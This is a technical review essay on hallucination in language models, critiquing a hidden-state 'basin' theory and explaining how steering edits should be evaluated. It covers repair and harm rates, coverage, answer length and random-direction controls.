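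An uninformative prompt can still activate many of a model's internal concepts. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, describes feeding a model increasingly degraded input until it was nearly meaningless. The number of active concepts rose, as if the model were compensating for the missing signal. The average state over such prompts may therefore be a blend of the model's habitual guesses rather than a neutral state. That would fit the theory in one respect, since we would expect a hallucinating model to fall back on habitual guesses.

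### The trapping argument

Let f be everything a layer does to a hidden state, and r_next the default state at the following layer. Cherukuri and Varshney call a layer *radially contractive* if, for every state h in the basin,

|f(h) − r_next| ≤ α |h − r|, with α below 1

A contractive layer brings the state closer to the default by at least a fixed proportion. Applying this bound repeatedly gives the trapping theorem. A state that enters the basin is at most R from the default, so it is at most αR away after one contractive layer and at most αⁿR away after n. With R = 10 and α = 0.9, the distance is below 3.5 after ten layers. Any information about the question that remained in the state shrinks along with the distance, and no later layer in the block can restore it.

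This arithmetic is correct, but the theorem assumes nearly everything of interest. The hard part is showing that real layers contract, and the argument for that has several gaps.

One problem is in the definition. If h is exactly r, the right-hand side is zero, so f(r) must equal r_next. But r_next is the average of the layer's outputs, while f(r) is its output on the average input, and for a nonlinear function these generally differ. For example, the inputs 1 and 3 average 2, whose square is 4, but their squares average 5. Allowing an error of up to e per layer repairs the definition. The distance then stops shrinking at around e/(1 − α), which is 5 for α = 0.9 and e = 0.5, so states can still get stuck near the default but no longer collapse onto it.

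A larger gap concerns α itself. Cherukuri and Varshney derive it for layers whose attention is spread almost evenly over the tokens, as

α = L_norm (1 + L_att + L_mlp)

where each L limits how much one component can magnify a small difference between two states. The components are normalisation (a rescaling step), the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron. The proof takes L_norm to be below 1 and concludes that a suitable choice of radius will bring α below 1 too. That doesn't follow. With L_norm = 0.9, L_att = 0.2 and L_mlp = 0.3, α is 1.35, and the layer may push states apart.

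The proof also puts normalisation after the layer has added its outputs to the residual stream. The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models in the experiments don't normalise the running sum there. Without that step the factor is 1 + L_att + L_mlp, which is never below 1, so the proof doesn't show that the layers contract. Real layers could still contract if what they add points back toward the default, but someone would have to measure it. Cherukuri and Varshney counted how often states entered and escaped the basin in Llama-3.2-1B on one question set. That is a sensible check, although states can stay inside the basin simply because it is large.

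The paper also doesn't settle when contraction should occur. The theorem about α requires attention to be nearly uniform, but according to an earlier remark, layers contract when attention concentrates and preserve information when it spreads broadly over a rich context. Some independent evidence supports the theorem's condition. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found that attention in the first layer was more diffuse on false answers than on true ones when the prompt included a relevant passage. Without a passage, the pattern was weak or absent. However, more diffuse attention can still be far from uniform.

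Invented answers usually fit the question, which also contradicts the theory if it is taken literally. The theory implies that any two trapped states should produce the same output whatever the questions were, much as mixing at full strength makes every state equal to the reference. When Chang and Yasin asked a model about El Anatsui's honorary doctorate, it gave the wrong answer but still named a university, so its hidden state must have kept most of what the question was about.

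Cherukuri and Varshney's weaker version of the claim avoids this objection. In it, layers contract states only along some directions, and states drift freely along the others. A model could then keep the topic and type of answer while losing the particular fact. This version seems much more plausible, but testing it would require measuring distance only along the contracting directions, whereas their detection scores use the whole hidden state.

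### Which tasks should show a collapse

Cherukuri and Varshney expect the geometry of hidden states to depend on how many valid answers a task has. A factual question has one, and when a model misses it, its state should fall back to the default. A summary can take many valid forms, so the states for good and bad summaries should both be widely scattered. For common misconceptions, the model confidently retrieves a false memory, and its state should look much like the state for a true one.

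A variance ratio measures collapse by dividing the spread of the hidden states for truthful answers around their own average by the same quantity for hallucinated answers. A high ratio means the hallucinated states are bunched together more tightly than the truthful ones. In Llama-3.2-1B the ratio was 10.0 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts from supplied paragraphs, and 4.55 on HaluEval QA, which pairs each question with a correct and a hallucinated answer. It was only 1.45 on HaluEval's summaries and 1.16 on TruthfulQA. Gemma 2 2B showed a smaller contrast, with 1.82 on HaluEval QA and 1.01 on summaries.

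These figures fit the verbal account, but they don't fit the theorem that is supposed to explain them. For a task with A valid answers, it states that

variance ratio ≥ C log₂(A + 1)

where C is a constant for the model. The right-hand side grows with the number of valid answers, whereas the measured ratio is highest where there is only one. Suppose a document has a million acceptable summaries. The logarithm is then about 20, and Llama's ratio of 1.45 forces C to be no more than about 0.07. For a question with one answer the logarithm is 1, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 0.07, which rules out almost nothing. Letting C vary from task to task would remove the conflict, but the formula would then predict nothing about how tasks differ.

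*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* reports the opposite pattern, with genuine answers clustering more tightly than hallucinated ones. However, it compares embeddings of finished sentences across repeated answers to a single prompt, while the variance ratio compares hidden states across many questions. Both findings could be true, since correct answers to the same question say the same thing but correct answers to different questions are about different things.

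A further result, the separation lemma, is meant to show that truthful states rarely stray into the basin. It assumes that their average distance from the centre is at least D and concludes that the probability of finding one within a smaller distance R is at most R/D. Cherukuri and Varshney derive this from Markov's inequality, which for a quantity X that is never negative states that

P(X ≥ a) ≤ (average of X) / a

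This limits how often X can be large when its average is small. The lemma relies on the converse, that X is rarely small when its average is large, which is false. Suppose half the truthful states lie exactly at the centre and half lie 20 away. Their average distance is 10, so for R = 1 the lemma implies that at most 10% of them are inside the basin, but half are. A valid bound also requires knowing how much the distances vary. If they have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most 4/81, or about 5%, of the states lie within a distance of 1.

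For misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney propose several basins instead of one. They cluster the hallucinated states from TruthfulQA, assign each state to its nearest cluster centre and interpret each cluster as one type of misconception. Their theorem proves that distinct centres divide the states into nearest-centre regions. This is true of any set of distinct points, so it is not evidence that the regions correspond to misconceptions or that states are drawn into them.

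### Ranking wrong answers above right ones

The main experiments test whether distances can distinguish hallucinated answers from truthful ones. They measure this with *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, not where to set a threshold or what will happen to the answers above it.

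The score in these experiments is

(distance to the truthful average) / (distance to the hallucinated average)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Both averages come from labelled answers. The centre of the basin has therefore changed from the average over uninformative prompts to the average over known hallucinations, and the paper uses one symbol for both. Cherukuri and Varshney don't report how far apart the two centres are. Without that comparison, a high AUROC shows that two labelled groups have different averages. It doesn't show that hallucinated states move toward a default.

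For each combination, the table gives the AUROC at the best layer. FEVER consists of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.912 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | – |
| HaluEval QA | 0.727 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.571 | 0.704 |
| FEVER | 0.515 | 0.670 | 0.702 | 0.728 | – | – |
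| HaluEval summaries | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.669 | 0.663 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | 0.607 | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.738 | 0.944 | 0.939 |

In the four small models, the scores roughly follow the order the theory predicts, with factual questions highest and summaries and misconceptions much lower. FEVER is an exception, because each claim has one correct verdict but the scores are no better than for misconceptions. Cherukuri and Varshney write that scores for TruthfulQA and summaries stay around 0.5 in every model, but in their table no model scores below 0.6 on TruthfulQA, and they mark a basin as present there in five of the six models.

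The two larger models reverse the expected order. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.571 on HaluEval QA, where a basin should be clearest, and 0.944 on TruthfulQA, where true and false memories should be indistinguishable. Mistral 7B shows the same reversal less sharply. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. Limited computing power restricted these runs to 1,000 examples, compared with 20,000 for the small models on HaluEval QA. The 95% confidence interval around 0.571 runs from 0.503 to 0.731, so even its upper end is far below 0.944.

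Aiersilan trained linear probes on the same two larger models, using 400 examples per dataset. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.998 on HaluEval QA in both models, and on TruthfulQA they reached 0.914 in Llama and 0.904 in Mistral. The hidden states of these models therefore contain information that separates HaluEval's true answers from its false ones. Aiersilan's setup differs from Cherukuri and Varshney's in two ways that could affect the scores. A probe learns how much weight to give each direction, whereas a plain distance weights them all equally. Aiersilan also included HaluEval's supporting passage in the prompt, and Cherukuri and Varshney did not. But the smaller Llama models scored above 0.98 with plain distances and no passage, so neither difference explains why Llama-3.1-8B did so badly.

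The perfect scores on MuSiQue come from layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B and layer 3 in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen. Both small Llama models also do best on HaluEval QA at layer 3. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and it would be odd for a model to have done that after one layer. The early layers more likely encode something simpler about the text, such as the length of the answer, its last token, or whether its words occur in the supplied paragraphs. Aiersilan's probes, by contrast, did best in the middle of the network.

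Answer length is a plausible confound. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, including in HaluEval. On three other question sets, answer length alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. That is well below 0.98, so something else must contribute. For instance, if HaluEval's false answers were more often full sentences, a final full stop would distinguish many of them from the true ones. One could test this by scoring answers on length and last token alone, then repeating the experiment with right and wrong answers matched on both.

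The reversal would be even stranger if surface cues were involved, because they are in the text, and an 8-billion-parameter model reading the same answers should pick them up as easily as a 1-billion-parameter model. The best layer for Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval QA was layer 0, the last token's embedding before any layer has acted on it, so no later layer did better than 0.571. A fall of that size suggests that the samples or the processing differed between the runs. Cherukuri and Varshney acknowledge that filtering out invalid samples left few usable ones in some runs.

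The hallucinations in these experiments may not be the model's own. The paper describes its hidden states as coming from the model's own generation, but its prompt templates for MuSiQue and HaluEval QA already include an answer, and the labels come from the benchmarks. Aiersilan also used supplied answers and lists this as a limitation. A model's hidden states when it reads a supplied wrong answer may differ from its states when it is about to generate one.

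The milder claim, that some kinds of hallucination are harder to separate than others, has better support. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on what a model knows about the subject from those that don't. Detectors were significantly worse at catching the ones that do. This result fits the idea that a confidently recalled misconception looks like a recalled fact, but the larger models' high scores on TruthfulQA don't fit that idea.

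### Basins around facts instead

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, describe nearly the opposite geometry. In their account, each learned fact has its own basin, and a model hallucinates when a question has no basin. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to memorise five-digit codes for 1,600 invented identifiers, so they knew exactly which facts it had learned. They took the centre of each fact's basin to be the average final-layer state over differently worded prompts about its identifier.

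When the model recalled a code correctly, its state was close to one of these centres. When asked about an identifier it had never seen, the model still gave a code, but its state was far from every centre. Distance to the nearest centre separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for the model's uncertainty about the next token. On 196 ordinary factual questions, without the special training, the AUROC was 1.000 for distance and 0.622 for uncertainty.

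Both accounts could be true, because a state far from every fact might still be near the default. Neither paper measured both distances on the same states. But the results for 60 unseen identifiers do not favour a common default. In 31 cases the hidden state moved into the basin of another identifier, and in the other 29 it settled nowhere. The model was more confident in the 31 cases, but it mostly did not give the other identifier's code. Of the invented codes that matched a memorised one, only about 16% belonged to the nearest identifier. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a bias in the model's output layer. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) offers another account, in which the model commits to a wrong trajectory with the first token it generates.

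If hallucinating states collapse toward one default state, steering them all the same way could help. If Liang and colleagues are right, steering has to move the model's state into the basin of one particular fact, which isn't possible for a fact the model never learned because that basin doesn't exist.

### The adaptive edit and its evidence

Cherukuri and Varshney use their geometry mainly to decide how hard to push. They object to constant strengths because these also disturb answers that were already right. Their method runs the unedited model on the prompt and computes two numbers from its hidden states. One is the smallest distance to the basin centre across the layers they plan to edit. The other is the average rate of contraction,

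κ = |h_next − r_next| / |h − r|

If a state is 10 away from the centre at one layer and 8 away at the next, κ is 0.8. A value below 1 means that the state is approaching the centre. A small classifier, such as a logistic regression trained on labelled truthful and hallucinated examples, converts the two numbers into a strength. The model then generates its answer with the edit

h' = h + λ(d, κ) v

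where d is the smallest distance and v is the usual difference between the truthful and hallucinated averages. The strength is set once per prompt, so it can't respond if the model goes wrong halfway through a long answer. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its output is always above zero, and even a prompt that looks safe gets a slight push.

The direction v is computed without the uninformative prompts. An edit that moved states away from the default would be h' = h + λ(h − r). That would exaggerate everything that distinguishes a state from the default, including any error, so the labelled difference is probably the better choice. With that choice, though, the default state could at most affect the strength of the edit. The paper's list of settings also gives v with the opposite sign, which would push states toward hallucination unless the experiments subtracted v.

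To show that the basin causes hallucinations, Cherukuri and Varshney mixed truthful hidden states h with the average hallucinated state m, using h' = (1 − s)h + sm for values of s from 0 to 1. They then estimated the probability of hallucination with a logistic classifier trained to tell truthful states from hallucinated ones. The classifier's estimate rises with a weighted sum, w · h', which moves steadily from w · h to w · m as s increases. Since training makes this sum higher for hallucinated states, the estimated probability is almost bound to rise, even if the mixing would not change a word of the model's output.

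They also injected the shift while the model was generating, so that later layers processed the altered states. This is a real intervention, but they tested it on only five prompts and again took the probability of hallucination from the classifier. Comparisons with random and perpendicular directions don't solve this problem, because the classifier learned to respond to the difference between the two groups and should react less to other directions. They also report the result as a ratio, which obscures its size, since a fivefold rise could be from 1% to 5% or from 18% to 90%.

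The experiments on reducing hallucination used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters: both small Llama models and Qwen on HaluEval QA, and Llama-3.2-1B on MuSiQue. Cherukuri and Varshney plot the results against the strength λ but do not compare the learned strength with a constant one, so the adaptive part of the method remains untested. All four model-dataset pairs also had an AUROC of at least 0.98, the range where surface cues are most likely to contribute. If the difference between the averages partly encodes the length or format of an answer, the edit could lower the classifier's estimate by changing the answer's form without correcting the false statement.

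## Measuring whether fabrication fell

Researchers need to score the model's output with and without an edit to tell whether it reduced fabrication. They should decide what to score before tuning anything, or the tuning will favour whichever edit strength happens to score well.

An evaluation should record truth, informativeness, answer length, and coverage (the share of questions the model answers rather than declines). If the task supplies a document, the evaluation should separately score how well the document supports the answers.

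The result also depends on whether the judge checks every claim or only the main point, since an answer with the right name and an invented date passes the looser check. Huang points out that a model can raise the share of supported claims in a long answer by dropping difficult statements, so evaluations should report the number of supported claims as well as the share. Revising an answer to raise its support can also change what it was meant to say. Huang cites a comparison of two systems that revise drafts against retrieved evidence. On Natural Questions, one raised the support score by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases, while the other gained 8.0 points and preserved it in 90%.

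### Declining more often

Two quantities determine how often a user receives a false answer:

error per submitted question = coverage × error among answered questions

The last term is the *selective error*. A model that answers 80% of questions and gets a quarter of those wrong gives a false answer to 20% of all questions. If it declines a random half of the questions it would have answered, it gives a false answer to only 10% of all questions, although its remaining answers are no more accurate.

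OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA. The last column follows from the others:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |

The newer model gave false answers to 26% of the questions, compared with o4-mini's 75%, but it also gave slightly fewer right ones. If o4-mini had answered only 48% of the questions, with the same error rate on those it answered, its false answers would have fallen to 36% of all questions. Users may well prefer the newer model, since admitting ignorance usually does less damage than giving a false answer. But reporting only the drop in false answers would suggest that the model had learned many more facts.

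Selective error can also mislead, because it falls whenever a model declines questions it would have got wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tests a training method rather than steering. It reports that Qwen3-8B, after training, declined 55.2% of the questions in one factual set, and that its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But 40.2% of the remaining 44.8% is only 18% of all the questions, so the model gave fewer right answers in total than before.

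Whether the extra refusals are useful depends on which questions the model declines. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) defines recall as the share of known questions that the model chooses to answer. Recall stays high if a method makes the model decline only questions it can't answer correctly. Measuring recall requires an estimate of what the model knows, which could come from asking each question in several paraphrased forms. Tracking individual errors also helps, because it shows whether the model corrected an answer or stopped giving one. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), longer reasoning removed some of Grok-3 mini's hallucinations on SimpleQA, but in 93.1% of those cases the model had stopped attempting the question.

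### A joint score that rises while truthfulness falls

A model can also change in the other direction and start answering more. A historical example comes from DoLa, which edits word probabilities instead of hidden states. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, read a next-word prediction from an early layer, compared it with the final one, and favoured words whose probability had grown in between. They also tested contrastive decoding, which favours words that a large model rates more highly than a small one does. These are the TruthfulQA results for the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA:

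| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |
| Contrastive decoding | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 62.7% |

DoLa raised the joint score by 17.4 points while truthfulness fell by 6.1. This could happen because TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful. The unmodified model attempted 61.9% of the questions. If every refusal was credited as truthful, it answered 24.4% of all questions truthfully, or 39% of those it attempted. With DoLa, it attempted 91.8% and, on the same assumption, answered 48.2% of all questions truthfully, or 53% of those it attempted. The model was more accurate when it answered, but it answered so many more questions that false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6% of all questions. Contrastive decoding had a selective error similar to DoLa's but scored far higher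 on truthfulness because it declined most of the questions.

Truthfulness fell only at this size. In the three other LLaMA models that Chuang and colleagues tested, it rose along with the joint score, which counts answers that are both truthful and informative. The inference-time intervention experiments instead multiplied the average for truthfulness by the average for informativeness. That method would give the unmodified model 43.1% instead of 31.7%, because its refusals would raise the truthfulness average and its informative falsehoods would raise the informativeness average.

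### Repairs and harms

Even at fixed coverage, a net gain can conceal a lot of damage. Huang proposes a paired design that would expose it. The experimenter runs every question with and without the edit, holding the prompt, evidence, decoding rule and answer key fixed, and scores both final answers. This gives four counts:

| | Right with the edit | Wrong with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | n₁₁ | n₁₀ |
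| Wrong without it | n₀₁ | n₀₀ |

With N questions in total,

accuracy change = (n₀₁ − n₁₀) / N

repair rate = n₀₁ / (n₀₀ + n₀₁)

harm rate = n₁₀ / (n₁₀ + n₁₁)

Huang has not run the proposed experiment, which covers questions on which the hidden states deviate from a reference partway through the network. The experimenter selects these questions using only the unedited runs, so the edit cannot affect the selection. The same four counts work for any steering method.

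Suppose that a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and two edits each bring the total to 650:

| | Repaired | Harmed | Accuracy change | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edit | 60 of 400 | 10 of 600 | +5 points | 15% | 1.7% |
| Second edit | 200 of 400 | 150 of 600 | +5 points | 50% | 25% |

The second edit breaks a quarter of the answers that were already right. The two would also behave very differently on other questions. If a model starts with a share p of its answers right, the change is

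(1 − p) × repair rate − p × harm rate

If the rates carry over to an easier set with p = 0.8, the first edit gains 1.7 points and the second loses 10. The first edit helps until the model is right 90% of the time, but the second helps only until it is right two thirds of the time. A high harm rate therefore does more damage as models improve. The second edit's gain is also less certain. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample, the 95% interval for the gain is about 3.4 to 6.6 points for the first edit and 1.3 to 8.7 for the second.

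Harm rates can be high in practice. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) tested self-checking on financial questions whose answers must meet several requirements. After checking its own draft, a model met 8.1% of the requirements it had missed but stopped meeting 6.7% of those it had met. By the formula above, such a check helps only if the draft met fewer than about 55% of the requirements.

In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered a model's choice between calling a tool, asking for information, answering directly and declining. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the edit corrected 107 wrong decisions and made 52 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 55. Another 46 wrong decisions became different wrong decisions, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The edit acted only when a classifier detected a likely error, but 93 of the decisions it acted on were already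 right. The 52 harms were 20% of all the decisions that had been right but 56% of those the edit acted on, so a report on a selective edit needs both figures.

Refusals need their own row and column, because replacing a wrong answer with a refusal does not repair it, and replacing a right answer with a refusal is a loss even though the model said nothing false. If the model samples its words at random, two unedited runs will differ, and comparing them shows how many apparent repairs and harms come from chance.

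### Descriptions that end early

Longer answers have more room for errors, so an edit can lower a hallucination score by making the model stop sooner. Zhang and colleagues documented this in models that describe images. In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they requested detailed descriptions of 1,000 photographs and counted the captions that named at least one absent object. They compared two existing steering methods, VTI and Nullu, with their own, MESA. MESA learns a small disturbance of the image features that provokes hallucination while leaving most of the word probabilities alone, and takes its steering direction from the resulting shift. Recall is the share of the objects actually present that the captions mention. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

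| Method | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among all mentioned | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |

VTI made the captions about a fifth shorter. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues fed the model a fixed text and measured, at each step, the gap between its score for ending the caption and its highest score for any other token. VTI consistently narrowed this gap, which made an early end more likely.

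A rough estimate of the effect of caption length assumes that absent objects appear independently and at a constant rate throughout a caption. Under that assumption, shortening the captions from 98.7 to 80.3 would by itself reduce the share with absent objects from 48.8% to about 42%, which accounts for most of VTI's improvement. In a second model, Qwen-VL, VTI reduced the share from 38.7% to 31.4%, and length would account for nearly two thirds of that drop. For MESA in LLaVA-1.5, the estimate based on length alone is 47%, far above the measured 31.0%.

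Nullu left output length almost unchanged but produced more rare words and fewer common ones. This could affect the score because, as Huang explains, the benchmark recognises only a fixed list of object categories and their synonyms, so an invented object outside the list is not penalised. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the change in wording affected the score.

MESA has side effects too. Its captions were 5% shorter, and when the model sampled its words at random, they were 10% shorter and recall fell from 77.6% to 73.4%. Zhang and colleagues chose MESA's strength based on its results on this benchmark, which probably favours MESA somewhat.

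### Controls for a credible report

Any large enough shift in a model's hidden states changes some answers, so researchers should repeat the experiment with shifts of equal size in random directions. In Li and Li's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the real steering direction. On Mistral-7B, the real direction gained 12 decisions, while random directions gained 29 on average.

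Beating random directions is only a modest achievement, however. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out that almost all random directions in a model's high-dimensional hidden-state space are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, and that vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. They matched directions by how much each changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. They also built harder comparisons by randomly flipping the sign of each example pair's difference before averaging. Their vector, meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false claims, beat all 320 random directions but only 316 of the 320 flipped ones, too few to pass their preset test. However, a quarter of the flipped directions still pointed substantially the same way as the original vector, so it was partly being compared with itself.

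A prompt-only baseline is just as important, because an instruction needs no access to hidden states. In a 50-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produced no hallucinations when given only an instruction, though both needlessly declined 10% of the answerable items. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) used steering to give an automatic judge a more honest answer for comparison. This raised the judge's AUROC from 0.846 to 0.911, while asking for honesty instead raised it to 0.876, nearly half as much.

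The calibration set must be separate from the test set and preferably split in two, one part for computing the vector and the other for choosing the layer and strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four models and froze every setting before the final test. The average shift toward the intended answer was 12.5 percentage points on the tuning data and 12.4 on new data, so the gains did not come from overfitting to the tuning data. The test set must also be large enough that a single answer has little effect on the score. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a truthfulness test on half of a 10% subset of TruthfulQA, or about 41 questions, where each answer changes the score by 2.4 points.

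Raj's results also show why multiple-choice tests are not enough. When the models chose between two supplied answers to TruthfulQA questions, the hallucination vectors moved them the intended way in seven of eight conditions. Raj also had the models write free-form answers to 24 prompts, which an automatic judge rated from 0 to 4 for hallucination. The average rating rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with it, whether the vector pushed toward hallucination or away from it.

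Raj did not compare that judge with human raters, and an automatic judge may not agree closely with people. Luo and colleagues tested theirs against three people, and it scored 0.562 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so they did not draw firm conclusions from its wider results.

The steered and unsteered models' answers should match in length and coverage (the share of questions answered) before anyone compares their error rates. To match length, the experimenter can cut the unsteered answers to the length of the steered ones and score them again. To match coverage, they can rank each model's answers by confidence, keep the same share from both, and compare the error rates among those answers. They can also require an answer to every question, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does in a second test, so that an edit that works only by making the model decline shows no gain.

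## Testing whether the reference direction changes answers

A probe can detect wrong answers by reading the hidden state along some direction, but steering along that direction may not correct them. The direction may mix truth with other information, or the later layers may not use it to compute the next word.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering direction

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (n + 1, n) for a true answer and (n − 1, n) for a false one, where n is the topic of the question. When n = 5, the true state is (6, 5) and the false one is (4, 5). When n = −3, they are (−2, −3) and (−4, −3). The first number alone doesn't reliably indicate truth, since 4 goes with a false answer here and −2 with a true one. But the first number minus the second is always 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). The average true state minus the average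 false state is (2, 0).

Adding (2, 0) to the false state (4, 5) gives (6, 5), the true state for the same question. Adding the probe's direction (1, −1) instead gives (5, 4). The probe's reading is now 1, as it should be for a true answer, but the edit has changed the topic, because (5, 4) is the true state for a question with n = 4.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a range of directions

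w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹ (m_true − m_false)

where m_true and m_false are the average states, Σ describes how states vary within each group, I is the identity matrix and c is a constant. A small c gives a direction like (1, −1) in the example, and a large c gives nearly the difference of averages. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction lay closer to the difference of averages than the best probe did. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and it fits the earlier result that inference-time intervention worked better with the difference of averages than with probe weights.

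The difference of averages can also fail, because a direction can track a property without controlling it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control models, distinguishes three cases. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on new examples of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works on inputs altered to change the property. It is steerable only if moving the hidden state has the effect that altering the input would have had. A high AUROC on held-out questions establishes only weak decodability.

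Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, trained a vector only to detect hallucinations. They added it after the model had finished answering, which pushed the final hidden states of true and false answers apart without changing the answers themselves. Using 32 labelled examples and additional unlabelled answers, they reached an AUROC of 0.842 on TruthfulQA.

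Steering can also work when the answer is hard to read from the hidden states. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a steering vector made a Llama model name countries' capitals with 88% accuracy, although projecting the model's hidden states onto its vocabulary almost never revealed the answer. A trained probe might have found it more often.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

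Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors on questions that a model could usually answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. When at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking" if they were longer than 200 tokens, which nearly all were. These overthinking errors made up 31% of all wrong answers. Missing knowledge can't easily explain them, so they should be good candidates for steering.

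A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The abstract reports this as balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups, but the results section gives the balanced figure as 62.3%. Always guessing the larger group would be correct 66.7% of the time, and the probe identified only 34% of the overthinking cases. A different probe separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

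Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed steering, most of them on all 1,273 test questions. They included differences of averages, probe weights, edits at three or five layers, vectors recorded at the end of the prompt, and combinations of up to five directions. None produced a significant improvement. The table shows two of them, along with two other kinds of edit:

| Edit | Change in accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate |
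|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vector for each type of error | −0.2 points | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| One vector shared by all types of error | −12.1 points | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 points | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Small nonlinear network | +2.8 points | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Liu says the fixed edits had almost no effect, which is fair for those aimed at a particular type of error but not for the shared vector. Even when accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, hundreds of answers changed. Some would have changed without steering, because Liu sampled words at random, and unsteered accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Steering along the 81.5% probe's direction raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. At twice the strength, it lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

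The result held in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, where nine configurations changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions, the vector for a particular type of error produced no net change in accuracy, while the shared vector lowered it by 7.0 points. To check that the code worked, Liu used it to steer refusals, and the number of borderline requests that the model refused rose from 4 to as many as 9 out of 50. With the same code, accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points, but none of the gains were significant.

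Liu attributes this to overlap between the overthinking direction and computation the model needs for right answers. About 88% of the vector, measured by squared length, lies along a direction common to all errors. On a 300-question subset, removing it did more damage than removing any of ten random directions, so the model probably uses it. Timing may matter too. At the end of the prompt, a probe could barely predict overthinking (54.4% balanced accuracy), so much of the signal appears only as the model writes. Most of the vectors, however, came from the last token, when the answer was already complete.

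Some methods did improve accuracy. The nonlinear network, which computes a different shift for each hidden state, corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. This gain is statistically significant but needs replication because the unsteered runs varied so much. Taking a majority vote over ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%, and using a probe to choose among ten answers raised it by 5.3 points. When Liu withheld the 40% of answers with the lowest probe scores, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points.

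*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in medical triage. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 65 of 144 urgent cases, although probes separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The steering vector was the average state for flagged urgent cases minus the average for missed ones. Steering at a strength of 1 corrected 5 of the 79 misses but lost 5 of the 65 correct flags. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 misses and lost 4 correct flags.

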